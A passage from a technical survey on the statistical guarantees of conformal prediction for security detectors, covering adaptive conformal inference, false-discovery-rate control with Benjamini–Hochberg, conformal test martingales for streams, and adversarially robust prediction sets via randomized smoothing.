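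Every part of this assumption is hard to meet with security data. The ratio must be finite, so weighting cannot help with a type of file that had no chance of appearing in the calibration data. The theorem also takes the ratio as known, while a company has to estimate it. When attackers start using a legitimate remote-administration program, the program looks the same as before but is more often part of an attack, so the distribution of labels for the same input has changed. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains that standard covariate shift requires the new distribution to be fixed in advance, independently of the training data. An attacker who probes the detector and adapts to it violates this condition. Weighting methods exist for inputs that depend on earlier data, but computing the weights requires knowing the form of that dependence, and a defender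 usually does not know how an attacker adapts.

### Adjusting the error level as labels arrive

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop all assumptions about the data and adjust the error level after every prediction. The method starts with some level α(1) and updates it by

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)),

where α is the target, γ is a step size, and err(t) is 1 if the set at step t missed the true label and 0 if it contained it. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.045, which makes the next sets larger. A hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

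The long-run error rate follows from simple bookkeeping. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

average error − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT).

When the level is at or below 0, every set contains all labels, so the next prediction cannot be an error and the level rises. When it is at or above 1, every set is empty, so the next prediction is an error and the level falls. A level that starts between 0 and 1 therefore stays between −γ and 1+γ, and the average error over T predictions differs from α by at most (1+γ)/(γT). After 10,000 predictions with γ = 0.05, the difference is at most 0.21 percentage points. This bound holds for any sequence of inputs, even one chosen by an adversary who fully knows the method.

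The bound is weaker than it sounds for a security team, because a rule can meet it without looking at any input. A rule that repeatedly returns all labels nine times and then an empty set once has an error rate of exactly 10%. The adaptive method can behave similarly. Angelopoulos and colleagues study a close relative that adjusts the score threshold instead of the error level. With a constant step size, its coverage repeatedly swings between values near 0 and values near 1, even on independent data from an unchanging distribution. Steps that shrink at a suitable rate remove the swings if the scoring model stabilizes, but they also make the method slower to react to later changes.

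An attacker could exploit the update directly. Suppose he sends 170 very ordinary inputs in a row, each with a p-value above 0.95 for its true label. All of them are hits, so the error level rises from 0.1 to 0.95 with the numbers given above. If he then sends a malicious file, the prediction set will include its true label only if that label's p-value is above 0.95. A miss would barely change the long-run average after so many hits.

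The method also needs the true label after each prediction. Analysts investigate only a small part of the traffic, and the labels they are most likely to get wrong are those of attacks that nobody noticed. If the prediction set for such an attack contains only "clean" and the log also records it as clean, the method counts the prediction as correct and raises the error level when it should have lowered it. The bound then applies to errors measured against the logged labels rather than the true ones.

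### Missed attacks

Even with perfectly exchangeable clean data, the false-alarm guarantee does not ensure that a detector catches attacks. A detector with random scores flags attacks no more often than clean files, and some detectors can flag them even less often. For example, a detector that scores programs by how many system calls they make will flag almost no malware that makes few calls, while its false-alarm rate stays at α.

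No distribution-free theorem can guarantee that a detector will catch attacks of unknown form. Any detector that doesn't flag every input lets some through, and an attack that consists of one of those inputs will always be missed. Whether one of them can be a working attack depends on the software and the network, and a calibration set of clean files provides no information about that.

The proof does not guarantee that a detector will catch attacks, even when they differ greatly from clean traffic. A detector's power can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between attacks and clean traffic. At a distance of 0.05 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, no detector catches more than 6% of attacks. A larger distance raises this limit, but a detector may still fall far below it. For example, an attack that always sends the same unusual file can be at distance 1 from clean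 traffic, and a detector whose score overlooks the unusual part will still miss it.

A guarantee therefore needs an assumption about the attack. One option is to assume a limit on how much the attacker can change an input. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) does this to keep coverage under attack. Another option is to assume that future attacks are exchangeable with known ones. Class-conditional calibration then limits how often the set for an attack leaves out the label "malware". However, a set with both labels counts as correct for either class. If the company raises an alarm whenever the set contains "malware", it catches at least 1−α of these attacks but also raises an alarm for every clean file whose set contains both labels.

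Calibration cannot remove this trade-off. Vovk compares the p-values with the classifier's ROC curve, which shows the two error rates at every possible threshold. When the classifier outputs a single number, the pair of p-values for the two labels always lies very close to the curve measured on the calibration set. With 600 ordinary messages and 400 spam messages, the distance is at most 0.003. Once the user limits how much ordinary email the filter may flag, the amount of spam that gets through depends on the classifier.

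## Proofs about anomaly alarms on many inputs and on streams

A harbour authority can look for suspicious ships by recording the tracks of normal traffic, scoring how far each new track departs from them, and raising an alarm when the track's conformal p-value is at most α. Laxhammar and Falkman developed this alarm version of conformal prediction for such surveillance problems and called it conformal anomaly detection. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) presents a software package that applies it to existing detectors.

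The bound on false alarms applies to one track at a time. At α = 0.01, an authority that tests 10,000 normal tracks should expect about 100 false alarms, and the bound does not limit the share of its alarms that are false. To bound that share, called the false discovery rate, the authority has to consider all the p-values together, which are not independent because they are all computed from the same calibration set.

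### Why p-values from one calibration set move together

If the calibration scores happen to be low, all clean inputs look more unusual than they should, and their p-values are all too small. Bates and colleagues show that with n calibration examples and no ties, the p-values of any two clean inputs have a correlation of 1/(n+2). Applying the same function, such as the logarithm, to both p-values doesn't change this correlation. With 999 calibration examples it is only about 0.001, but its effect adds up over thousands of inputs.

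Fisher's combination test can raise too many false alarms when all the p-values in a batch come from the same calibration set. A company might use the test to check whether a batch of m inputs, such as one machine's connections over a day, contains any anomaly. The test adds up −2 log p over the batch and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a limit that independent, uniform p-values would exceed only 5% of the time. For such p-values, the sum has mean 2m and variance 4m. Sharing a calibration set of n examples multiplies the variance by about 1 + m/n. With three new inputs per calibration example, the variance is four times as large and the standard deviation twice as large. The limit is then only 0.82 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.645, so a clean batch exceeds it 20.5% of the time instead of 5%.

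That figure is a large-sample limit, averaged over calibration sets, and holds for any model and any data. For one calibration set in ten, the test raises a false alarm on at least 71.7% of clean batches. Bates and colleagues give a correction that divides the sum's deviation from 2m by √(1 + m/n) before comparing it with the usual threshold. In large samples, this brings the false alarm rate back to 5% on average over calibration sets.

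### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

In 1995, Benjamini and Hochberg published the standard method for controlling the false discovery rate. For m p-values and a target rate α, the method has three steps.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most rα/m.
3. Flag the r inputs with the smallest p-values, or none if no such r exists.

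Suppose α = 0.1 and ten files have p-values of 0.002, 0.008, 0.034 and 0.037, with the other six above 0.2. The limits for the four smallest are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The third p-value is above its limit, but the procedure still flags all four files because the fourth is below its limit.

The limits are based on the fact that we expect at most about mt clean inputs to have a p-value of t or less. If r inputs have a p-value of t or less, the estimated share of false alarms among them is mt/r, and the procedure picks the largest cutoff t that keeps this estimate at or below α. A proof has to account for the fact that the cutoff depends on the p-values and the p-values depend on each other.

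Bates and colleagues solve the second problem by showing that the p-values have a specific form of positive dependence. When one clean input has a higher p-value, the calibration scores are probably high, so the other p-values tend to be higher too. Benjamini and Yekutieli had proved in 2001 that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate under this kind of dependence, so the rate is at most α times the share of clean inputs in the batch. The clean inputs must be independent of each other and of the calibration data, but the anomalies may depend on one another, as they would if they came from a single attack.

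Later authors found a proof that needs only counting. For a score cutoff s, let C be the number of calibration scores at or above s, R the number of new inputs at or above it, and V the number of clean inputs among those R. Bashari, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Derandomized novelty detection with FDR control via conformal e-values*, write the Benjamini–Hochberg rule in these terms. It takes the lowest cutoff at which

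m(1+C) / ((n+1)R) ≤ α.

The cutoff now starts below all the scores and rises past one score at a time. If we ignore the anomalies, exchangeability makes each remaining calibration or clean score equally likely to drop out next. With probability V/(V+C), the next score to drop is a clean input's and V falls by one. Otherwise C falls by one. Averaging over the two cases shows that a step leaves the expected value of V/(1+C) unchanged, or lowers it if no calibration scores remain. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is a martingale, and no stopping rule based on what has happened so far can raise its expected value. The ratio starts at m₀/(n+1), where m₀ is the number of clean inputs in the batch, so its expected value at the chosen cutoff is at most that. The rule also ensures that (1+C)/R ≤ α(n+1)/m at that cutoff. Multiplying the two bounds shows that the expected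 value of V/R, which is the false discovery rate, is at most αm₀/m.

### How many calibration examples a batch needs

The company with 999 clean calibration files can't get a p-value below 0.001. Suppose it tests 10,000 files at a false discovery rate of 10%. For the procedure to flag r files, the r-th smallest p-value must be at most 0.00001r, which reaches 0.001 only when r = 100. The procedure therefore flags either no files or at least 100. It flags files if 100 of them score above every calibration file, or if 200 have a p-value of 0.002 or less.

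About ten clean files will have a p-value of 0.001 by chance, so about 90 malicious files must also have that p-value before any are flagged. If one file in 10,000 is malicious, the batch contains only one, and it will almost never be flagged, even if a perfect detector scores it above every other file.

A larger calibration set solves this, but it has to be very large. On the network with 100 attacks among a million events a day, the procedure needs roughly 90,000 clean calibration events to flag the attacks at a 10% false discovery rate, even if the detector scores every attack above every clean event. If only half the attacks score that high, it needs roughly 180,000.

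Testing the files in smaller batches makes a single malicious file easier to detect, but most of the alarms can still be false. With 100 files per batch, the limit for a single file is 0.1/100 = 0.001, so one extreme file is enough to raise an alarm. In a batch without malware, every alarm is false, so the false discovery rate is the probability of raising any alarm, here about 10%. Over 100 batches, the company gets false alarms in about ten and catches at most one malicious file. About nine in ten of the day's alarms are therefore false, even though each batch meets its guarantee. This can happen because the false discovery rate is an average over batches, and a batch without alarms counts as having no false ones. I consider this the main trap in the definition for a security team that faces rare attacks.

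Hennhöfer and colleagues' software can also smooth the calibration scores into a continuous curve, which allows arbitrarily small p-values. But they warn that this version is not conformal and has no finite-sample guarantee.

### A guarantee for the calibration set in hand

The ten clean files at 0.001 are an average over calibration sets. For one calibration set in ten, the expected number is 23 or more, because none of the 999 files has a very high score. Moving the threshold from the 900th to the 912th score, as in the earlier example, protects against an unlucky calibration set at only one error level. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure chooses its cutoff after seeing the data, so the protection has to cover every cutoff at once.

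Bates and colleagues raise the p-values so that, for at least a share 1−δ of calibration sets, the false-alarm rate at every threshold t is at most t. If a company flags inputs with a p-value of at most i/(n+1), its true false-alarm rate behaves like the i-th smallest of n uniform random numbers. Bates and colleagues choose limits b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability 1−δ, all n sorted numbers lie below their limits, and they replace the p-value i/(n+1) with bᵢ.

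With 1,000 calibration examples and δ = 0.1, this raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest, 0.001, to 0.0046. A textbook bound that adds the same margin everywhere would raise the smallest to about 0.04, too large to be useful for testing many inputs. Once the calibration set is fixed, the p-values of new clean inputs are independent, so for those calibration sets Fisher's test works again and the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds without averaging over calibration sets. But because the smallest possible p-value is larger, the procedure would need about 460 files at that minimum in the example with 10,000 files, instead of 100.

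Bates and colleagues tested this on simulated data for 100 imaginary companies. Each company had its own 1,000 training examples, 1,000 calibration examples and 100 test sets of 1,000 inputs. A tenth of the test inputs were outliers, with a wider spread than the clean data. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the adjusted p-values kept the rate within the target for at least 90% of the companies, while the ordinary p-values did so only on average over all companies.

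They then randomly split seven public data sets into training, calibration and test data, again with 10% outliers in each test set. The detector was an isolation forest, which scores an input by how few random cuts separate it from the rest. The table gives five of the results at a target of 20%. The second figure in each false discovery column is the 90th percentile over the random splits.

| Data set | False discovery rate, ordinary | False discovery rate, adjusted | Power, ordinary | Power, adjusted |
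|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card fraud | 19.1% / 22.8% | 16.2% / 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Network intrusion (KDDCup99) | 19.4% / 23.0% | 13.1% / 16.8% | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Shuttle | 19.6% / 22.8% | 16.3% / 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| Digits | 20.2% / 26.6% | 5.2% / 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Cover | 9.9% / 29.7% | 4.4% / 14.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The adjustment reduces power only slightly where the detector separates outliers well, but removes most of it where the detector doesn't. On another data set, ALOI, neither version detected anything. Pooling inputs helped a great deal. With Fisher's test on batches of ten and a target of 10%, power on the digits rose to 96.8% with ordinary p-values and 81.4% with adjusted ones.

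These conditions are favourable because random splitting makes the clean data exchangeable and a tenth of the test inputs are outliers, a thousand times the share of attacks on the example network. The detectors and data are also old, but Hennhöfer and colleagues got a similar result on the shuttle data in 2026, with 18% false discoveries at a target of 20% and 99% power.

### Learned scores and repeatable alarms

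An ordinary anomaly detector is trained only on clean data, which doesn't show how attacks will differ. AdaDetect, a method by Marandon and colleagues, gets some of this information from the batch under test. As Bashari and colleagues describe it, AdaDetect trains a classifier to tell clean training data from a mixture of the calibration and test inputs. If the mixture contains attacks, the classifier can learn what sets them apart. The calibration examples aren't labeled as such in the mixture, so the classifier treats them and the clean test inputs alike. Their scores therefore remain exchangeable, and the counting proof still applies. The benefit should be small when a batch of 10,000 contains one attack, since a single attack gives the classifier almost nothing to learn from.

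The results of both methods depend on how the user splits the clean data, so another analyst who splits the same data differently may flag different files. Averaging p-values over splits is awkward because they are dependent, so Bashari and colleagues average e-values instead. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 for a clean input, so a large one is evidence of an anomaly. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, no matter how they depend on each other.

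For each split, the method finds a Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff and gives every input above it the value (n+1)/(1+C), and every other input zero. The values of the clean inputs add up to (n+1)V/(1+C), which is at most m₀ in expectation by the counting argument. This bound on the sum is enough for the proof, even if the individual values are not proper e-values. The method then averages each input's values over the splits and flags the r inputs with the largest averages, where r is the largest number for which each of those averages is at least m/(rα). Each flagged clean input adds 1/r to the share of false alarms, and 1/r is at most α/m times that input's average. Summing over the clean inputs and taking expectations gives a false discovery rate of at most α.

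In simulations with ten splits, the method's lists of flagged inputs varied less between repeated analyses than AdaDetect's. The method found more outliers than AdaDetect when the outliers stood out clearly, but fewer when they didn't. It requires training a model for every split.

Full conformal detection does not require splitting the data, but its p-values depend on each other in more complicated ways. According to Bashari and colleagues, this makes it hard to control the false discovery rate without losing much power or doing a lot of computation. Lee, Popov and Ren proposed a full-conformal method for this task in 2025.

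The dependence also becomes a problem when the detector takes context into account. A login at three in the morning may be common on the network as a whole but very odd for an accountant. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, give more weight to examples with a similar context when they judge how unusual an input is. Their p-values are valid individually but lack the positive dependence that Benjamini–Hochberg needs. The method therefore computes a separate limit for each input, treating that input as one more calibration example. This restores control of the false discovery rate in finite samples if the calibration and test data have the same mix of contexts. Reweighting for covariate shift can also destroy the positive dependence, so a company that corrects for a changed mix of laptops and servers cannot rely on the finite-sample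 guarantee when it applies Benjamini–Hochberg to the weighted p-values.

### The share of false alarms in one batch

A false discovery rate of 10% is an average over batches, so half the alarms in a particular batch may be false. The guarantee requires the analyst to fix the target rate α beforehand. If she finds too few alarms at 5% and moves to 10% and then 15%, the false discovery rate is no longer guaranteed to be at most 15%.

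Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, address both problems with a bound on the realised share of false alarms among flagged inputs. The bound holds at all cutoffs at once, with a probability the user chooses. The p-values depend only on the ranks of the scores, so the joint distribution of clean p-values depends only on the numbers of calibration and test inputs. Clean batches can therefore be simulated by replacing the unknown scores with uniform random numbers. From these simulations, the researchers construct a curve G(t) such that, in 90% of clean batches, the share of p-values at or below t stays under G(t) for every t. With at least 90% probability, a real batch of m inputs then has at most mG(t) false alarms at every cutoff t, and dividing this number by the number of flagged inputs bounds the share of false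 alarms.

Two refinements tighten the bound. The first estimates the maximum number of clean inputs in the batch. The second uses the fact that each additional flagged input can add at most one false alarm. The analyst can inspect the list, try several cutoffs and keep whichever she likes.

In a simulation with 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test inputs, a tenth of them outliers, the bound held at every cutoff in 96 of 100 runs, above the target of 90. Because the bound covers all cutoffs, it can be loose at any single one, including the one Benjamini–Hochberg would choose. Song and colleagues still assume that clean data are exchangeable, and they leave changes between calibration and test data to future work.

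### An attacker who changes a few p-values

An attacker may try to make clean inputs look suspicious, either to discredit a detector or to hide an attack among false alarms. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (Chen, Szechtman and Seri, 2025) studies an attacker who sees all the p-values, knows which inputs are clean and can change a few inputs. The clean inputs that the attacker changes are not exchangeable with the calibration data, so the guarantee no longer holds.

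The procedure helps the attacker because its cutoff rises with the number of flagged inputs. Suppose 1,000 files give no alarms at α = 0.1. If he lowers one clean file's p-value to 0.0001, the procedure flags it, and the only alarm in the batch is false. Each further file whose p-value he lowers enough to be flagged raises the cutoff by another 0.0001, which can cause the procedure to flag clean files he never touched.

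The damage an attacker can do depends on the real anomalies. A few extra false alarms hardly change the share of alarms that are false when there are many anomalies with tiny p-values. But if the anomalies look much like clean inputs, the procedure usually flags little, so a single change can dominate the result. Chen and colleagues simulated 1,000 p-values, 100 of them from anomalies, with a 10% target for the average share of false alarms. One change brought that average to 75% when the anomalies differed from clean data by one standard deviation, and to 14% when they differed by two.

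Chen and colleagues repeated the attack on conformal p-values for credit-card transactions. Without interference, the procedure kept false discoveries to its target, but altering a small number of p-values pushed them well past it. The attacker in these experiments knew which transactions were genuine. Chen and colleagues argue that he hardly needs this knowledge, because when most inputs are clean, a random choice from those with high p-values will nearly always pick clean ones. In practice, it is harder to produce an input with the p-value he wants, which requires some knowledge of the detector's score.

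A small calibration set makes it harder for an attacker to trigger false alarms by altering clean files, because with n calibration files no p-value can fall below 1/(n+1). In the batch of 10,000 files with 999 calibration files, he would have to alter about 90 clean files before the procedure flagged anything. The same limit makes real malware harder to flag, so it is not a reason to prefer a small set.

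### Betting against exchangeability in a stream

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs a complete batch, but network events or prompts to a language model arrive one by one. Online versions of the procedure decide on each input as it arrives. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that these versions are more conservative in practice because they cannot use later p-values.

Vovk and colleagues took up another problem in 2003: detecting that the stream as a whole has changed. Their conformal test martingales treat it as a betting game. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that p-values will be small. After each p-value p, the game multiplies his capital by a factor, for example

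εp^(ε−1), with ε between 0 and 1.

For ε = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. If the p-values are uniform and independent, the factor averages exactly 1, so the capital is a martingale. Large growth in the capital is therefore evidence that the stream is no longer exchangeable.

The alarm goes off when the capital reaches some level λ. In a fair game, the probability that this ever happens is at most 1/λ, by Ville's inequality. To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as he reaches λ. His expected capital at any given time is still 1. If he has reached λ by that time with probability q, those cases alone contribute at least λq to the expected value, so q is at most 1/λ. This holds for a stream of any length. With λ = 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

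The bound does not limit how long the alarm takes to sound. If the p-values are uniform between 0 and 0.25 after an attack begins, then with ε = 0.5 the logarithm of the capital grows by 0.5 per input on average, and capital that starts at 1 reaches 100 after about nine inputs. But during normal operation the logarithm falls by 0.19 per input on average. After 1,000 normal inputs, the capital is so low that it takes about 400 attack inputs to reach 100.

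One remedy is to divide the initial capital among many gamblers who start at different times. If the gambler who starts at input s gets a share of 1/(s(s+1)), the shares add up to 1 and Ville's inequality still applies. The gambler who starts just as the attack begins has about a millionth of the capital and needs about 37 inputs to raise the alarm. Hennhöfer and colleagues include a method based on restarts in their software for this reason.

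The choice of bet also matters. If an attacker sends one input with a p-value of 0.001 among every 99 normal ones, the alarm with ε = 0.5 never goes off, because the gambler loses far more on the normal inputs than he wins on the attack. With the milder bet ε = 0.95, his capital reaches 100 after about 2,800 inputs on average. Nobody knows the right ε in advance, so Vovk and colleagues also divided the capital among different values of ε.

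Ville's inequality applies only if each factor averages at most 1 given everything that came before. P-values from one fixed calibration set do not ensure this, so the inequality does not automatically cover streams of them, as Hennhöfer and colleagues warn. If the calibration scores are too low, all later p-values are too small, and a gambler who learns from past p-values will eventually profit although nothing has changed. The calibration-conditional p-values of Bates and colleagues can avoid this problem. They are independent once the calibration set is fixed, and for a share 1−δ of calibration sets, no bet on small p-values has an expected gain. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most δ + 1/λ.

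The original method instead ranks each input among all earlier ones, breaking ties at random. In an exchangeable stream, the newest input's rank is independent of how the earlier inputs rank among themselves, so the p-values are independent and uniform. But as attack inputs accumulate in the comparison set, later attacks of the same kind look ordinary and the gambler stops winning, so the alarm may never go off if it has not done so early.

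## Proofs for test inputs altered by an attacker

Robust conformal prediction keeps its coverage under evasion by assuming a limit on what the attacker can change. The attacker starts with an original input x, which is exchangeable with the calibration data, and replaces it with an altered input x̃ such that

‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of the change. The defender fixes the norm and the limit ε in advance. The attacker may know the model, the calibration set and the method, but cannot change the calibration data. Attacks that change it, known as poisoning, require separate proofs.

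Most results are for image classifiers and the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour photo of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.125, the attacker can change one number by 0.125 or all of them by about 0.002, which is too little to see. Two other common norms are ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes, and ℓ∞, the largest absolute change.

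Changes of this size are enough to break the ordinary guarantee. In *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction*, Ghosh, Shi and colleagues (2023) attacked 90% prediction sets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have small photos in 10 and 100 classes, and on ImageNet, which has larger photos in 1,000 classes. Their attack followed the model's gradient in small steps, with ε set to 0.125 for CIFAR and 0.25 for ImageNet. Coverage fell below 80% on all three datasets.

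A robust prediction set C has to satisfy a stronger condition:

P(C(x̃) contains the true label for every x̃ within ε of x) ≥ 1 − α.

Because this covers all permitted alterations at once, it makes no difference how the attacker searches for one.

### The argument most methods share

The original input is exchangeable with the calibration data, so its ordinary prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 1−α. If the robust set for the altered input includes every label from that ordinary set, it also contains the true label with probability at least 1−α.

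The defender doesn't see the original input but knows that it lies within ε of the one received. For each label, she computes a lower bound on the nonconformity score over all inputs within ε of the received one, and keeps the label in the prediction set if this bound is at most the ordinary threshold q. The original input is among those inputs, so any label that scored at most q on it also has a bound of at most q and is kept.

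For example, suppose the malware classifier scores each label as one minus its probability and keeps labels that score at most 0.55. It gives a malicious file a malware probability of 0.60, so "malware" scores 0.40, "clean" scores 0.60, and the set contains only "malware". An attacker then pads the file until its malware probability falls to 0.40. The scores swap, and the set contains only "clean". Now suppose the defender has proved that no permitted change moves a score by more than 0.25. She subtracts 0.25 from both scores, which become 0.35 for "malware" and 0.15 for "clean", so the set contains both labels. The attack no longer produces a confident wrong answer, but the analyst is left with an undecided file. The original file would also have received both labels, so this protection makes predictions less informative even when nobody attacks.

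The defender can also make the correction during calibration. She replaces each calibration score with an upper bound on how high an attacker could raise it, then computes the threshold from these worst-case scores, which are still exchangeable. She computes these bounds only once, one per calibration example, while correcting at test time requires a bound for every label of every new input. But correcting at test time lets her change ε without recalibrating.

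Like ordinary coverage, robust coverage is an average over all inputs, so a defender who wants it to hold for malicious files has to calibrate each class separately. The shared argument also works within a class, but the original malicious file must be exchangeable with the malware in the calibration set. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a new malware family, even if its author alters nothing.

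### Randomized smoothing

The hard part is bounding how far the score can move. A neural network's output can jump after a tiny change in its input. Randomized smoothing gets around this by adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the scores:

ŝ(x, y) = average of s(x + δ, y), with each number in δ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

This average changes slowly for any model whose scores lie between 0 and 1. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around it, and moving x by ε moves the cloud by ε without changing its shape. Suppose the average score is p. Of all possible score functions with that average, the one whose average rises most is 1 on one side of a flat boundary, 0 on the other, and has its boundary at right angles to the move. Measured along the direction of the move, x lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations inside the side with score 1,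 where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is at most z. The move adds ε/σ to this distance, so

ŝ(x̃, y) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(ŝ(x, y)) + ε/σ).

Gendler and colleagues introduced the first method with this kind of guarantee, randomized smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP), at ICLR 2022. Their score is Φ⁻¹(ŝ), the probit transform of ŝ. No permitted alteration changes this score by more than ε/σ, so they add ε/σ to the threshold.

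With σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.125, the threshold rises by 0.5 on the probit scale. A threshold of 0.90 is 1.28 on that scale, and adding 0.5 gives 1.78, which converts back to about 0.96. If the score is one minus a label's probability, a label now needs an average probability of only 0.04 to stay in the set, instead of 0.10.

More noise makes the correction smaller. With σ = 0.5, the threshold rises only to 0.94. But noise also obscures the image, which makes the classifier less accurate and the prediction sets larger. Zargarbashi and colleagues found that weak noise gives smaller sets when ε is small, but these sets grow quickly as ε increases.

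### The sampling error and its correction

Nobody can compute the exact average over all possible noise for a neural network, so in practice a program estimates it from a limited number of noisy copies. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) pointed out in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* that this invalidates RSCP's guarantee, because the bound of ε/σ holds for the exact average and RSCP made no allowance for errors in the estimate. RSCP, which Romano and Weng had helped develop, had still held up in experiments.

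Bounding the error of every calibration score is a poor fix when the calibration set is large. With 10,000 calibration examples and 99.9% confidence in each bound, the chance that all the bounds hold is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.005%, if the errors are independent.

Yan and colleagues avoid this by treating the estimate itself as the score. Each example gets its own independent noise, so the estimated scores are exchangeable and the threshold τ needs no correction for sampling. Only two estimates still need error bounds, those for the original and the altered test input. By Hoeffding's inequality, an average of N scores between 0 and 1 exceeds its expected value by more than

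b = √(−ln β / (2N))

with probability at most β, and the same holds for falling short. The corrected method, RSCP+, therefore keeps a label if its estimated score is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ + b) + ε/σ) + b.

It calibrates τ at coverage 1−α+2β to make up for the two bounds that may fail.

This correction is large. Yan and colleagues used 256 noisy copies and β = 0.001, which makes b about 0.116. Adding this to a threshold of 0.90 gives about 1.016, which is above the highest possible score of 1, so every label stays in the set. With ε/σ = 0.5, the same happens for any threshold above about 0.64. In their experiments, RSCP+ with the original scores returned every possible label for every image (10 for CIFAR-10, 100 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet), which meets the guarantee but gives no information about the image.

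Yan and colleagues changed the scores so that raising the threshold admits fewer extra labels. They replace each score by its rank among the scores of 500 further examples, then pass the rank through a steep S-shaped curve centred on the 90th percentile. A score at the 89th percentile becomes 0.02 and one at the 91st becomes 0.98. Few true labels then score close to the threshold, so raising it admits few other labels. They also built a simulation of the robust procedure into the training of classifiers.

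| Data set | Labels | ε | RSCP+ with original scores | Best result | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.125 | 10 | 2.29 | 4.36 times |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.125 | 100 | 18.3 | 5.46 times |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.25 | 1,000 | 59.1 | 16.9 times |

The reported gains are the number of labels divided by the average size of the new sets, because the baseline returned every label. They show that robust sets can be informative, but they are measured against a method that nobody would use. The CIFAR-100 figure required the special training. The ImageNet figure required a tighter bound on the sampling error that accounts for the variance of the scores. With the same score but without that bound, the ImageNet sets still contained all 1,000 labels. Using more noisy copies also shrinks the sets, but slowly. On CIFAR-10, going from 256 to 4,096 copies reduced the average set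 from 2.29 labels to 1.82.

These experiments used residual networks, a type of image classifier from 2016. Researchers have since mostly tried to get smaller prediction sets from fewer noisy copies of each input.

### Bounds from the whole distribution of scores

RSCP's bound depends only on the average score. Suppose every noisy copy of one input scores exactly 0.5, while half the copies of another score 0 and half score 1. Both averages are 0.5, and with ε/σ = 0.5 the bound allows both to rise to 0.69. That bound is far too pessimistic for the first input. The noisy copies of the original and the altered input overlap, so if no copy of the original can score above 0.5, no copy of the altered input can either.

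Zargarbashi and colleagues use this in a method called CAS. They divide the range of scores into bins and, for each edge between bins, bound the share of noisy copies that score above it. Adding up these bounds limits the average score more tightly. CAS gave smaller prediction sets than RSCP on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a citation network, and its advantage grew with ε.

The main comparisons in the CAS paper leave out sampling error because RSCP did too. With both methods corrected for it on CIFAR-10, RSCP's prediction sets grew to nearly all ten labels at large ε, while those of CAS stayed small. The correction bounds the error of every calibration score, which was practical because the calibration sets had only 100 to 150 examples. The experiments also used 10,000 noisy copies per input, far too many for a scanner that handles millions of files a day.

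### One certificate for all inputs

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, reduced the number of noisy copies needed to about 150 on CIFAR-10. Their method, BinCP, converts each copy's score for a label into a yes if it is at most some cutoff and a no otherwise. The label stays in the prediction set if a large enough share of the copies get a yes. The steep curve of Yan and colleagues already comes close to a yes-or-no score.

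Suppose the user requires 90% of the copies to pass and chooses the cutoff so that the true label meets this requirement for 90% of the calibration examples (with the usual n+1 adjustment). By the flat-boundary argument, an alteration with ε/σ = 0.5 can reduce a share of 90% to no less than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.90) − 0.5) ≈ 0.78.

The robust rule therefore keeps every label for which at least 78% of the copies pass. This calculation, the "single certificate", applies to every input, whereas CAS needs at least one bound for each calibration or test example. Sampling error is also easier to handle, because the share of copies that pass has tight confidence intervals. CAS needed about 2,000 copies before its correction for sampling error stopped inflating the sets.

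Unlike the earlier smoothing methods, BinCP also works with scores that have no upper or lower limit. But 150 runs of the model for each input still take a lot of compute if the model is large.

### A single noisy copy

In *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) add noise once to each calibration example and once to the new input, then run split conformal prediction on the noisy data without estimating an average. The noisy examples are exchangeable, so the usual guarantee holds when there is no attack.

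To see what an attack can do, fix the calibration data and an original input, and let β be the probability, over fresh noise for that input, that its set contains the true label. The same flat-boundary argument shows that an alteration can lower this probability to no less than

c(β) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − ε/σ).

β varies across inputs, and only its average is known to be at least 1−α. Knowing the average is enough because c is a convex function, so the average of c(β) is never below c of the average β. For example, if half the inputs have β = 1 and half have β = 0.8, the average is 0.9. With ε/σ = 0.5, the bounds after an attack are 1 and about 0.63. They average about 0.82, which is above c(0.9) ≈ 0.78.

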